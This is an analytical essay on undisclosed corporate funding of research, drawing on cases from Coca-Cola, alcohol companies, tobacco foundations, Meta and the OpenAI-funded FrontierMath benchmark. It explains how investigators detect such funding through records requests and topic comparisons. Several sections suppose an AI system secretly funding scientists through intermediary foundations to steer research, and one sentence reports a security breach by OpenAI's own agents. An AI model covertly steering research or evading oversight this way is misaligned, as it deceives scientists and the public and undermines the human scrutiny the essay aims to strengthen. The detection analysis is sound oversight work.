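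Coca-Cola was also involved in conferences. In 2012 Applebaum sent researchers a memo saying that the company had no role in choosing topics for a large congress on physical activity. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* quotes emails in which she took part in choosing them. The congress's main sponsor that year was the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which Coca-Cola had set up and Applebaum ran. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* counts sixty conferences that the company supported through other organisations. Most of these organisations disclosed a link to Coca-Cola, but not always how close it was.

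### What the contracts allowed

Between 2015 and 2018, US Right to Know sent 129 records requests about Coca-Cola to public bodies in five countries. The requests produced 87,013 pages, in which researchers found five funding agreements with four North American universities. *Coca-Cola contracts could allow it to “quash” unfavourable research findings* (Mahase, 2019) describes the terms. Coca-Cola could comment on findings before publication and end a study early without giving a reason, though it did not control the daily work. Some clauses would also have let it keep the data.

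A company with these rights could stop a study that was going badly, and nobody outside would know it had existed. The researchers found no sign in the emails that Coca-Cola had ever done this, and a company spokeswoman made the same point in Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘should upload research contracts alongside papers’*. Such clauses are common in commercial research contracts. At least one scientist, John Sievenpiper of the University of Toronto, got softer wording after he objected that a clause giving Coca-Cola approval over communications was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'".

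Journals don't normally ask for contracts, so a reader of Sievenpiper's papers would have learned who paid but not what the two sides had negotiated. The researchers who studied the agreements recommended that authors attach them to their papers. That would be an easy reform, but it would reveal only the written terms.

### Checking Coca-Cola's list against published papers

After the Times story, Coca-Cola published lists of the people and projects it had funded since 2010. The lists covered about $120 million in research and partnerships in the United States, according to Mother Jones' *Coca-Cola Spends Millions Of Dollars Funding Research That—Surprise!—Says Soda Is Just Fine* (2015). Subsidiaries in other countries published lists too, and the combined lists named 218 people.

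Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, compared these names with the acknowledgements in scientific papers. They searched for "cola" in Web of Science, a database that has indexed funding statements since 2008, and found 779 papers. They removed those that thanked Pepsi-Cola or declared only a speaking fee or similar tie, which left 461 papers funded by some part of the Coca-Cola business. The parent company, its American affiliates and the subsidiaries that published lists had funded 389 of these, which appeared in 169 journals.

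The comparison covered 331 papers that met the date and other criteria of the company's lists. Only 42 of the papers' 907 authors were among the 218 names.

Coca-Cola's lists named less than 5% of the authors, but that figure makes the lists look less complete than they were. Coca-Cola had promised to name the people it funded, not all their co-authors, and a paper with ten authors can have only one grant-holder. Serôdio's team therefore removed every paper with a listed author and emailed each remaining paper's corresponding author.

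| Step | Papers | Authors not on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the comparison | 331 | 865 |
| After removing papers with a listed author | 152 | 527 |
| After adjusting for the survey replies | 128 | 471 |
| Authors who confirmed that Coca-Cola had funded them | 20 | 14 |

The team wrote to 131 people. Fourteen confirmed that Coca-Cola had funded them, 68 did not reply, and the other addresses no longer worked, apart from those of 29 people who denied receiving the funding that their own papers acknowledged. These 29 were two-thirds of those who answered, and most of the 471 unlisted authors may be innocent omissions of the same kind. The 14 confirmed cases are the firmest evidence that the lists were incomplete, but the 128 papers with no author on the lists, 39% of the total, suggest that the real gap was much larger. Some of those papers could have come from grants made before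 2010, but more than 400 unlisted authors remained when the team looked only at papers from 2012 onwards. Coca-Cola said that several people had declined to be named but had received only about $38,000 between them.

Serôdio and colleagues also checked the 176 listed people who did not appear in their sample. They could confirm that 38 were academics, and found no declared tie to Coca-Cola in those academics' indexed papers. Adding the 42 matches gives 80 people, about half of whom had acknowledged the company. This is a rough estimate of the sensitivity of acknowledgements, the fraction of real cases they reveal. It may be unfair to some of the 38, whose papers may have had nothing to do with the money. The team wrote in *Is Coca-Cola really a model of research transparency?* that they could not tell whether anyone had deliberately left out a tie to the company.

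One case shows how disclosure can stop at an intermediary. A French diabetes researcher registered a trial of sweetened drinks in January 2014 and named his employer, the Institute for European Expertise in Physiology, as the funder. Coca-Cola later disclosed in its French list that it had given the institute €719,000 for research on sweeteners between 2010 and 2014. The registration named a real funder but did not show that a soft drink company had paid the institute.

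The team then used software to sort the abstracts of the 389 papers into 20 topics. Energy balance, physical activity, diabetes and obesity accounted for more than half, which fits the network's message. Blair, the most prolific author, had received about $5.4 million. But the team did not sort a comparable set of papers without Coca-Cola funding, so the result can't show how far the company's topics differed from those of nutrition research in general.

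Coca-Cola has continued to defend its lists. Responding to a later study of the emails, a spokesperson said in Griffin's *Coca-Cola’s work with academics was a “low point in history of public health”* that the company updated its list regularly, had no right to prevent publication and had not independently funded health research since 2016. The word "independently" does not rule out shared funding, and in 2016 the company had said only that it would stop paying more than half the cost of a health study.

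### Alcohol money through an NIH foundation

The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned a $100 million trial to test whether one drink a day protects the heart. The institute was the official funder, but five alcohol companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken, Diageo, Pernod Ricard and Carlsberg) were to provide $67.7 million through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that raises private money for the agency (Borkowski, 2018).

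The companies were publicly named as funders before the trial began. Kenneth Mukamal, the lead investigator, told the New York Times in 2017 that he had had "literally no contact with the alcohol industry" while planning the trial, according to WRAL. In March 2018 the Times published a different account, based partly on emails and travel vouchers it had obtained under freedom-of-information law. The NIH's director ordered an inquiry, which published many of the emails that June.

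*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analysed records of the trial's planning. The trial's researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. Companies and trade bodies then discussed with researchers and officials which harms the trial would measure, who it would enrol and how it would communicate bad results. One note contained a promise that the trial would show the "J curve", in which light drinkers are healthier than abstainers, "in all its glory".

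The inquiry's outside reviewers found that the trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly. Its main outcome also left out heart failure. The trial "could show benefits while missing harms", even if every scientist reported the results honestly.

The trial began enrolling participants on 5 February 2018 and had 105 of its planned 7,800 when the NIH suspended it on 10 May, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2018). The agency ended the trial in June because the way officials had raised the money cast doubt on whether people would believe the results, according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018). Mukamal's hospital told Healio (2018) that it took the findings very seriously. The researchers have stood by the integrity of their decisions.

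Officials and scientists sought the money themselves and expected the same result as the donors, so this was not simply a case of companies manipulating a government agency. Officials also kept things from their superiors. In 2014 several of them discussed not telling NIH administrators about a new paper on the harms of moderate drinking unless someone asked, according to Scientific American. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the companies, officials and scientists produced the biased design together.

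The inquiry also noticed that the institute had cut its funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy, but concluded that research portfolios normally change over time. Mitchell's team was right that this needed further investigation, because a change in the institute's grants could affect the whole field, far more than one biased trial would. Emails about one trial aren't enough to settle the matter. An investigator would also need to compare the share of the institute's grants that went to each topic before and after its officials began courting the industry.

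### Foundations with a known funder

Some intermediaries have a publicly known funder. In 2017 the cigarette company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The pledge ended in 2023, and in May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*, the organization still has the same pool of money and has invested most of what remained in bonds.

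Much of the foundation's research concerns harm reduction, moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. It has paid Cornell University to train researchers in the economics of harm reduction, and San Diego State University's research foundation to study policies that affect access to these products. The foundation says it must help adults who are "unable or unwilling to cease nicotine use". Many independent researchers also favour harm reduction, and cigarettes are much more harmful than the alternatives. Philip Morris also sells those alternatives, so it has a clear commercial interest in harm reduction.

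The change of name makes that interest a little harder to see. A scientist who thanks Global Action to End Smoking in a 2026 paper names the funder accurately, but a reader who doesn't know the foundation's history won't learn that its money came from a cigarette company. The foundation's website doesn't always list all of its grants, so Tobacco Tactics compiles its own list from the foundation's tax returns.

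Japan Tobacco funds the Smoking Research Foundation, which dates from 1986. *An analysis of research grants allocated to researchers* (Shiga, Nakagawasai and colleagues, 2024) counted 633 people who shared in the foundation's grants in 2018. The foundation's annual report named the recipients but not the amounts, which would total about £2.2 million if every project received the maximum. Of the recipients, 361 were in internal medicine or pharmacology and 11 were in public health. Shiga's team argue that the foundation's preference for senior doctors at prestigious universities fits the tobacco industry's wish for influence. They may be right, but they did not compare the foundation with other Japanese funders, many of which probably favour the same people.

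### AI developers as funders

AI companies now fund research too, and at least one group of contributors did not know which company was paying. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems, to which dozens of mathematicians had contributed problems. Epoch publicly acknowledged on 20 December that OpenAI had paid for the work, the same day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test.

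Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI laboratory was providing money, without naming it. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them and that Epoch had kept some problems back.

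OpenAI's support stayed secret for only about six weeks after publication, and OpenAI had an obvious legitimate use for a good test. But the mathematicians could not have declared that support before then. The disclosure came when the contract allowed it, not because an outsider had found anything.

AI wealth may soon pay for much of the research that examines the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate a security breach by its own agents, relies on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the market value of the companies it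 examines.

Berger's figure is a projection, and donors who own AI shares may sincerely want strict oversight. Nobody has hidden Coefficient Giving's role, but a grantee can name the foundation accurately without telling readers what its donors own. If many donors have similar holdings, they could neglect the same questions without coordinating or intending to.

### Limits of declarations and requests

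A declaration also helps only if readers act on it. In a trial that Leslie John and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2019, a medical journal showed some peer reviewers the authors' declared conflicts of interest and withheld them from others. The two groups rated the papers' quality similarly. Perhaps the reviewers had good reason to judge the papers on their contents. But even readers who take every declaration seriously won't learn from them which studies went unfunded.

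Records requests are slow and cover only some institutions. West Virginia University took five months to release emails about the Global Energy Balance Network. The University of Colorado took eight months to release Peters's emails and a little over three to release Hill's. Private universities, companies and foundations generally don't have to answer requests at all, and Colorado's law exempts some of the foundations that raise money for its public universities. Federal agencies can also withhold commercial information. Hessari's *Conversations Between Coca-Cola and the CDC* describes requests to a US health agency, which withheld 102 pages on those grounds.

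Some of the exemptions exist for good reasons. The American Tradition Institute, a group that had received coal money, used Virginia's records law to seek the emails of the climate scientist Michael Mann. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Fossil Fuel Industry Harassed Climate Scientist Michael Mann*, the state's supreme court ruled unanimously in 2014 that the law did not cover university scientists' unpublished research. The ruling protects scientists from harassment, but it could also hide their discussions of that research with a funder.

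People who file records requests have their own interests. US Right to Know has received more than $800,000 from the Organic Consumers Association, and its director co-wrote several of the studies of Coca-Cola's emails. The group's choice of target may reflect its donors' views. That doesn't make the emails less genuine, and the researchers published many of them in full so that others could check the quotations.

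### What a scientist could declare about an AI

A scientist can declare only the funders she knows about. If an AI system paid her through a foundation, she would name the foundation, and no journal could fault her. Her readers would not see where the money came from, just as people who looked up the French sweetener trial could not before Coca-Cola published its list.

Journals could also ask who funds the foundation, but tracing the money through each additional organisation requires another truthful answer. If money passes through three organisations and each has a 50% chance of disclosing who paid it, roughly the disclosure rate among the 80 academics on Coca-Cola's lists, a reader could trace it all the way back only one time in eight. Even if everyone answered honestly, a reader could trace the money only as far as the last person who knew where it came from.

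Serôdio's comparison worked because two parties had each published an incomplete account of the same payments. An AI would probably not publish a list of grantees, but its developer might have the equivalent if it logged every payment and message that its systems sent on behalf of users. An investigator could compare that log with the acknowledgements in published papers, but somebody would first have to require the developer to keep and share it.

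Records requests look more promising because the recipients hold the evidence. US Right to Know got Applebaum's emails from universities, without Coca-Cola's cooperation. An AI that wrote to scientists at public universities would leave its messages in accounts it did not control. Investigators could see whether a foundation's supposed staff had proposed topics, chosen leaders or edited a mission statement. They could also compare what scientists at different universities had received.

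Records requests might not turn up anything as frank as the July 2014 proposal, because the promise of curing a disease might be enough to get scientists to take part. Investigators would also need to know what to ask for. US Right to Know could request emails that mentioned Coca-Cola, but someone who suspected an AI would probably have to start with a foundation whose awards looked odd and request everything its staff had sent.

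Requests could also help when a public funder uses AI to assess proposals. In 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom-of-information law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. A researcher could similarly ask a public research council for the instructions it gave its AI, the scores the AI returned and any summaries that officials relied on. The council might withhold parts that identified applicants, and it could release only what it had kept. A private foundation that used the same system would not have to answer such a request.

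## What the published record shows about funders

A private foundation can ignore a records request, but the scientists it funds still publish papers. Most papers list their authors and references, many name their funders, and anyone can collect these details from databases. An investigator can use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to check whether a funder's scientists work on a different mix of topics from other scientists. Researchers have done this for technology companies with ties to social media research, and a sociologist has done something similar for groups that cast doubt on climate change.

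### How to compare topic shares

The investigator starts by collecting a field's papers, usually by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The choice of keywords affects which papers the search finds. A search for the names of social media platforms, for example, would miss a paper about how rumours spread through networks in general.

The investigator next links the papers to funders. Funding statements are the obvious source, and authors' employers, CVs and companies' award announcements supply further ties. The investigator also needs a rule about how old a tie can be, because a grant that ended 15 years ago probably has little bearing on a paper published today.

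Researchers usually use a computer to sort thousands of papers into topics. One technique, bibliographic coupling, links papers that cite the same earlier work, since scientists who study the same question tend to read the same things. A program then looks for clusters of papers with many links to one another and few to the rest.

Another technique compares wording. A program turns each text into a list of word counts and calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, A and B:

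cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum, across all words, of one text's count times the other's. Each term on the bottom is the square root of the sum of one text's squared counts. If one paper uses "algorithm" three times and "headline" once, and another uses "algorithm" once and "headline" three times, their similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10), or 0.6. A longer paper that used "algorithm" six times and "headline" twice would score 1 against the first, because only the proportions matter.

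Finally, the investigator compares how often funded papers and other papers address a given question. If 50% of the funded papers address it and 30% of the others do, the gap is 20 points. Most gaps have an innocent explanation. For example, nearly all the papers that a heart charity funds will be about hearts, because that is the charity's purpose. Missed funding ties tend to make a gap look smaller than it is, because they cause funded papers to be counted as independent.

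### Ties to social media companies

Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West, Cailin O'Connor and Carl Bergstrom used this method in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (January 2026). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, for articles about social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals, then used shared references to identify the articles at the core of the subject. This left 295 papers by 1,210 authors, with more than 53,000 citations from other papers and references in 745 policy documents.

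For each author, the team recorded every year in which the author worked for, received funding from or did research with staff at any of four companies: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand. A paper had a disclosable tie if at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science.

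| What the team looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie that readers could find anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, in the paper or in other public data | 49% |

Readers could therefore see a tie in only about two-fifths of the papers that had one. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Science ran a news story about the study, and its headline appears in UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). The headline figure is the 29% of all the papers that had an undisclosed tie, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

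Some of these ties are slight. Past collaboration was the most common kind, followed by funding, and employment was rare. A scientist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago would count as having a tie, even if the new paper concerned Twitter. A paper is counted if even one author has a tie. Only 21% of the authors had one, but if every paper had four authors and ties were distributed at random among authors, 61% of papers would have at least one author with a tie.

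Bak-Coleman's team measured each scientist's ties to companies in "company-years", the number of years in which a company had funded or worked with the scientist, added up across companies. The average was 1.27 and the maximum was 33. The ties were far from randomly distributed, with the top tenth of authors having 79% of the total. Meta had ties to 14% of authors, Google to 8%, Microsoft to 6% and X to 1%.

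The few scientists with ties to the companies are prominent. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news stories and policy documents. The team could not tell whether the extra attention came from the companies' unique data, their publicity or their choice of scientists.

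### Editors, reviewers and missing grants

Prominent scientists also help decide what journals publish. The team identified 80 academics who edited 167 of the papers, and found that 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. About a third of the papers had an editor whose tie was recent enough to fall under the journal's rules, and none of those papers mentioned it. Of the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11% were by the editor's own recent co-authors. The team found no such cases among editors without ties.

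Some journals named their peer reviewers, and 30% of the 82 named reviewers had recent ties to the companies, although they may have told the editors privately. The team assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar and estimated that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie to one of the companies. This estimate is less alarming than it sounds, because reviewers who agree to be named may be unusual, and a paper would count even if its one reviewer with a tie had recommended rejecting it.

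The team could also read editors' CVs, which often list grants that never appear in a published paper. Funding statements and public lists of awards showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years and Google for 32%. The 14% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%, and CVs are incomplete too, but it is one of very few measurements of the sensitivity of public funding data.

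The 14% refers to years of funding, so it doesn't imply that the real number of papers with ties is seven times higher, which would be more papers than there are. A scientist with ten funded years needs only one recent visible year to count as having a tie. Since a small group received most of the money, many of the missing grants probably went to people the team had already identified.

The team has not released its data because it could not anonymize the scientists, so outsiders can't easily check individual cases. Its members did publish their own ties in detail, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 that listed West, though he received no money from it. Bak-Coleman told Science, in comments that appear in Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), that journals should audit all the social media research they have published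 and correct the record where authors broke the rules.

### More on headlines, less on platforms

The evidence about the research agenda comes from the papers' topics. The team's software used shared references to sort the papers into five clusters of 31 to 82 papers each, which the team labelled misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. If ties to the companies were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers in each cluster should have had them.

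Three clusters fitted this expectation. The misinformation sharing cluster had more papers with company ties than expected, and it included many experiments on why people share false headlines. The platform dynamics cluster had fewer than expected, and its papers were more likely to use words about the structure of networks. This matches the worry about industrial distraction, since company ties were more common in research on users' choices than in research on the platforms.

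The misinformation papers received about half as many citations each as the papers on platform dynamics. But there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two clusters had similar citation totals, and the misinformation papers got considerably more public attention overall. Company support may have made a topic prominent mainly by increasing the number of papers about it.

The clusters are small, so the method could miss a moderate preference. In a cluster of 31 papers, chance alone would often move the share with ties up or down by nine points, and the share would have to differ from 49% by about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. In a cluster of 82, the difference would have to be about 11 points. The normal share of ties in mental health research therefore doesn't rule out a preference there.

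### What climate groups wrote

Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, compared topics in a different kind of writing. He studied organisations that cast doubt on climate change, the 91 that Brulle had identified and another 73, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*. He used tax data to find which had received money from ExxonMobil or the foundations of the Koch family, who own an oil and chemicals business. The groups had other corporate donors, but earlier research had identified ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations as especially influential.

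For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), Farrell collected everything the 164 organisations had written about climate change from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 texts and more than 39 million words. He used a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each set. Shelton (2015) explains in *How did corporate funding influence the public's view of climate change?* that this version also took account of the year of each text and whether its publisher had corporate funding.

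Organisations with corporate money wrote more about the benefits of carbon dioxide and about climate change as a natural cycle, and these themes grew more dominant in their writing over time. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, reports that 84 of the 164 organisations had taken corporate money, and that funding made little or no difference to how much they wrote about Al Gore or about cap-and-trade laws, which limit emissions and let companies trade permits. This makes the result more convincing, because if funded groups had simply published more or had better writers, the difference would probably not be limited to some themes.

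In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) also mapped the ties between the organisations, using data on 4,556 people to link any two that had a person in common, such as a board member. He measured each organisation's centrality by how often it lay on the shortest route between two others. Those with ExxonMobil or Koch money were significantly more central, but neither an organisation's assets nor the amount of corporate money it had received made a significant difference. Farrell concluded that funding signalled entry into an influential circle. The donors might also have picked groups that were already well connected, and the lack of a significant effect from larger sums fits that explanation at least as well.

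In the same study, he used a form of cosine similarity to compare the groups' texts with newspaper articles. Texts from groups with corporate money were more similar to the articles, even after he controlled for the groups' type, age and wealth. This shows similar wording, but not that journalists had adopted the groups' views, because an article attacking a claim would use much of the same vocabulary as one repeating it.

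The groups Farrell studied were mostly advocates rather than scientists, so his work shows how to connect money with topics more than it shows anyone steering research. A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tried to link particular claims with particular donors, including donor-advised funds, but Brulle's funding records had so many gaps that only 14 observations remained after the researchers combined them with their own data.

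Farrell (2019), in *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, tried to get round this problem by tracing people instead of money. He listed 3,532 people connected with 116 organisations that spread misinformation about the climate, then searched for them in 20 years of records from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that had created Donors Trust and its sister organisation. The records included lists of event attendees and more than three million words of the association's publications. Organisations with ExxonMobil or Koch money had more matches. A match shows only that the association knew of someone, and a critical article would count as much as an invitation to speak. But it can give an investigator a connection to look into when the source of the money is undisclosed.

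### Why a gap doesn't show what the money did

Farrell wrote that corporate funding "influences" what the climate groups said. Bak-Coleman's team found a similar kind of gap but said only that their results were consistent with companies redirecting attention towards users. They could not establish why the gap existed. Industrial selection could explain it, but so could a real change in what scientists wanted to study. It was also unclear whether company support had made scientists prominent or companies had sought out scientists who were already prominent.

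The limits on data access that Bak-Coleman and colleagues had described earlier could also produce a gap. Scientists can study reactions to false headlines with an online survey, but to study an algorithm they often need the company's help. One might therefore expect company ties to be more common in research on platforms, so their scarcity is striking. But some work on network structure requires only public data or a computer model, and the researchers may never have had a reason to talk to a company.

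As in Morganroth's case, dates help to separate these explanations. Suppose that before their first company grant, a group of scientists devoted 40% of their papers to misinformation, compared with 30% for similar scientists who never got one. Afterwards, the funded group's share is 50% and the other group's is 35%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 15. The grants can't have caused the original gap, because it existed before the money arrived. The funded group's share rose by 10 points, but the whole field moved towards the topic by about five, so the grants might explain the other five. They might not explain even those, because a company might be good at spotting scientists who are about to change direction. The Dutch comparison of narrow winners and losers avoids this problem, but it requires a list of rejected applicants, which companies rarely publish.

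Even if the grants changed nobody's interests, they could still change the field, as Holman and Bruner's model showed. A full comparison would also have to include people who left because they didn't get a grant.

In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers from three major machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Companies published on fashionable topics about two years before universities on average. They may have been setting the agenda, but the same lead could arise if companies had more staff and computers and so got sooner to topics that universities were going to study anyway. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers thanked a company, but only three papers in the whole collection contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

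Companies can also influence topics through the tools they supply. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model. Companies had made nearly all such models. Scientists with no company funding would still have been choosing questions that a company's model could help answer, and a search of funding statements would have missed this. Aitken and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish capture from useful collaboration without evidence of intent or a way to know what would have happened otherwise, and they did not claim that companies had captured the field.

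### What Meta's documents added

In October 2026, nine months after the study of social media research, internal Meta documents became public in a lawsuit over harm to young users. The documents provided evidence of the company's intent, and O'Connor, one of the study's four authors, describes them in two essays. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026) writes that Meta had copied lawyers into risky discussions to keep them confidential, as tobacco companies once did, and that the judge rejected the tactic.

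The documents include a plan to propose a study of social media and young people's mental health to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Meta hoped to get credit for the idea and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". As a fallback, it considered working with another group and ensuring that the study did not evaluate its product's features.

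*What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes from a separate dispute inside the company. Meta's researchers wanted to follow young users over several years in a project with the University of Chicago, and its lawyers were trying to block or redesign it. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study limited to positive outcomes. Such a study could be accurate and still find no harm, because it would include no questions about harm.

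These plans concerned mental health, where the topic comparison had found nothing unusual. The study sorted papers into broad topics, so it could not distinguish a paper on how Instagram's design affects teenagers from one on how parents supervise them. The study had said that someone still needed to look for bias within topics. The Meta documents give a good reason to do so, but they don't show that the plans changed any published research. O'Connor, who chose which passages to quote, is a critic of the company.

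The documents caused trouble for scientists who had nothing to do with them. Minutes of some meetings recorded a wish for academics to disavow Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in young people's mental health. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) quotes The Guardian as saying it was unclear whether Meta had acted on the ideas. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who disagrees with Haidt, then had to deny that the company had paid her. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), she says Meta does not fund her research and never approached her about her public statements.

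Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. One executive had hoped that a critic, apparently the statistician Andrew Gelman, would write a "take-down piece", but Gelman says nobody from Meta contacted him about Haidt. Scientists can reach conclusions that suit a company without its help, so an investigator who treated such conclusions as evidence of funding would accuse innocent people.

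### How many papers it takes

A topic comparison can detect a hidden principal only if the principal changes a topic's share of papers by more than chance does. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 30% of them are on the topic the principal favours. The principal then funds 50 of the 1,000, and half of those 50 are on that topic. Of the other 950 papers, 30% are still on the topic, which is 285 papers. Adding the principal's 25 gives 310, so the topic's share rises from 30% to 31%.

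The standard error measures how much a difference between two groups typically varies by chance. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ papers and a topic share of *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)). The table uses 0.3 for *p* throughout. Many researchers would treat a gap of two standard errors as worth investigating and a gap of three as fairly strong evidence.

| What the investigator compares | Gap in topic share | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
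|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field this year and last year | 1 point | 2.0 points | 0.5 |
| All 50 of the principal's papers and the other 950 | 20 points | 6.6 points | 3.0 |
| Five papers from one of ten funders and the other 995 | 19 points | 21 points | 0.9 |
| Seven identified papers and the other 993 | 19 points | 17 points | 1.1 |
| Seven identified papers a year for seven years and all the others | 19 points | 6.6 points | 2.9 |

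In the first row, a one-point rise is about half a standard error. A field's topics often move that much by chance, so watching the whole field is nearly useless here. If the principal kept up its funding, an investigator would need about 38 years of papers from before the funding started and 38 from after to reach three standard errors, and by then other causes would have changed the field many times.

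The same 50 papers stand out if the investigator knows they belong together. In an ordinary sample of 50 papers from this field, 25 or more would be on the topic only about once in 400 times. But if the money came through ten apparently unrelated funders with five papers each, each funder's gap would be only about one standard error. A funder might have three of its five papers on the topic, which would happen by chance about 16% of the time.

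An investigator needs a reason to group funders that doesn't come from their publication records, such as a shared address or matching payments. Grouping funders because many of their papers are on the topic can make unrelated, neutral funders look coordinated. Among 100 neutral funders with five papers each, about 16 would have three or more papers on the topic by luck. Together, those 16 would have about 64% of their papers on it, a larger share than the real principal's 50%.

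In the last two rows, an investigator can link only 14% of the principal's papers to it, or seven of 50 a year. The gap is about one standard error after one year and approaches three standard errors after about seven years. The 14% is only an illustration, taken from the study of social media editors. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a concealed principal, and it could easily be zero. The result also holds only if the seven papers are typical of all 50. If scientists were more willing to name a funder on uncontroversial work, the identified papers might show no gap at all.

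The calculation treats papers as independent, but one laboratory may publish five papers on the same question from a single grant, and those five give an investigator little more evidence than one would. Real comparisons would therefore usually need more papers than the table shows.

### Looking for an AI's grants

If an AI system funded scientists through a foundation, an investigator with enough of the scientists' papers could show that the foundation favoured a topic, and perhaps that the field had moved towards it, but not whose preference it was. Bak-Coleman's team could start with four companies whose names and products were well known and look for ties to them. An investigator looking for an AI would have to start with an odd pattern and work back to an unknown principal.

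An investigator who checked every topic because the AI's goal was unknown would get false alarms, just as one who searched through recipients' features would. Narrower topics can help. Suppose a question normally gets 1% of a field's papers, and five of a foundation's 50 papers address it. Chance would produce that many less than once in 5,000 times. But real foundations specialise, and many would fail such a test for reasons they state on their websites. The investigator would have to read each foundation's stated purpose and keep only the foundations whose choices that purpose didn't explain.

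Weak signals from several funders could become useful if other evidence connected them. In the example with ten funders, each funder looks ordinary on its own, but an investigator who learned that the same office had written all their grant letters could combine their 50 papers and find a gap of three standard errors. Emails and payment records would therefore help this method more than a larger database of papers.

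The comparison is also slow, because scientists must first do the research and publish it. If an AI began making grants at the end of 2026 and the first papers appeared in 2028, collecting seven years of papers would take until the end of 2034. By then students would have trained in the favoured subject and some would be running their own laboratories. Investigators could save a couple of years by comparing grants instead of papers. Public funders often publish an award's title and summary soon after making it, but private foundations' tax returns sometimes describe a grant's purpose in only a few words.

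The method is rather better suited to an AI that assesses proposals. A funder knows every award it has made, so there is no missing 86%, and it can compare topic shares before and after it started using the system. One funder may make too few awards to show a small preference, but an investigator could pool awards from several funders that used the same model if they disclosed which model they used and when they adopted it. Applications would need the same before-and-after comparison, because AI writing tools could change what scientists propose even if the assessor had no preference.

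## How AI already affects research funding

Many scientists now use AI to write grant proposals, and a few funders use it to assess them. These tools can change which topics get funded even if nobody is trying to steer research. An investigator therefore needs some idea of how large these changes are before blaming one on a hidden principal.

### AI in American proposals

Funders rarely publish the proposals they turn down, so most researchers can study only the successful ones. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds with the help of two large American universities. They obtained every proposal that the universities had submitted to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. These included about 4,100 NIH proposals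 and 1,600 NSF ones, all confidential. They also analysed public summaries of about 74,000 NIH awards and 57,000 NSF awards from the same years.

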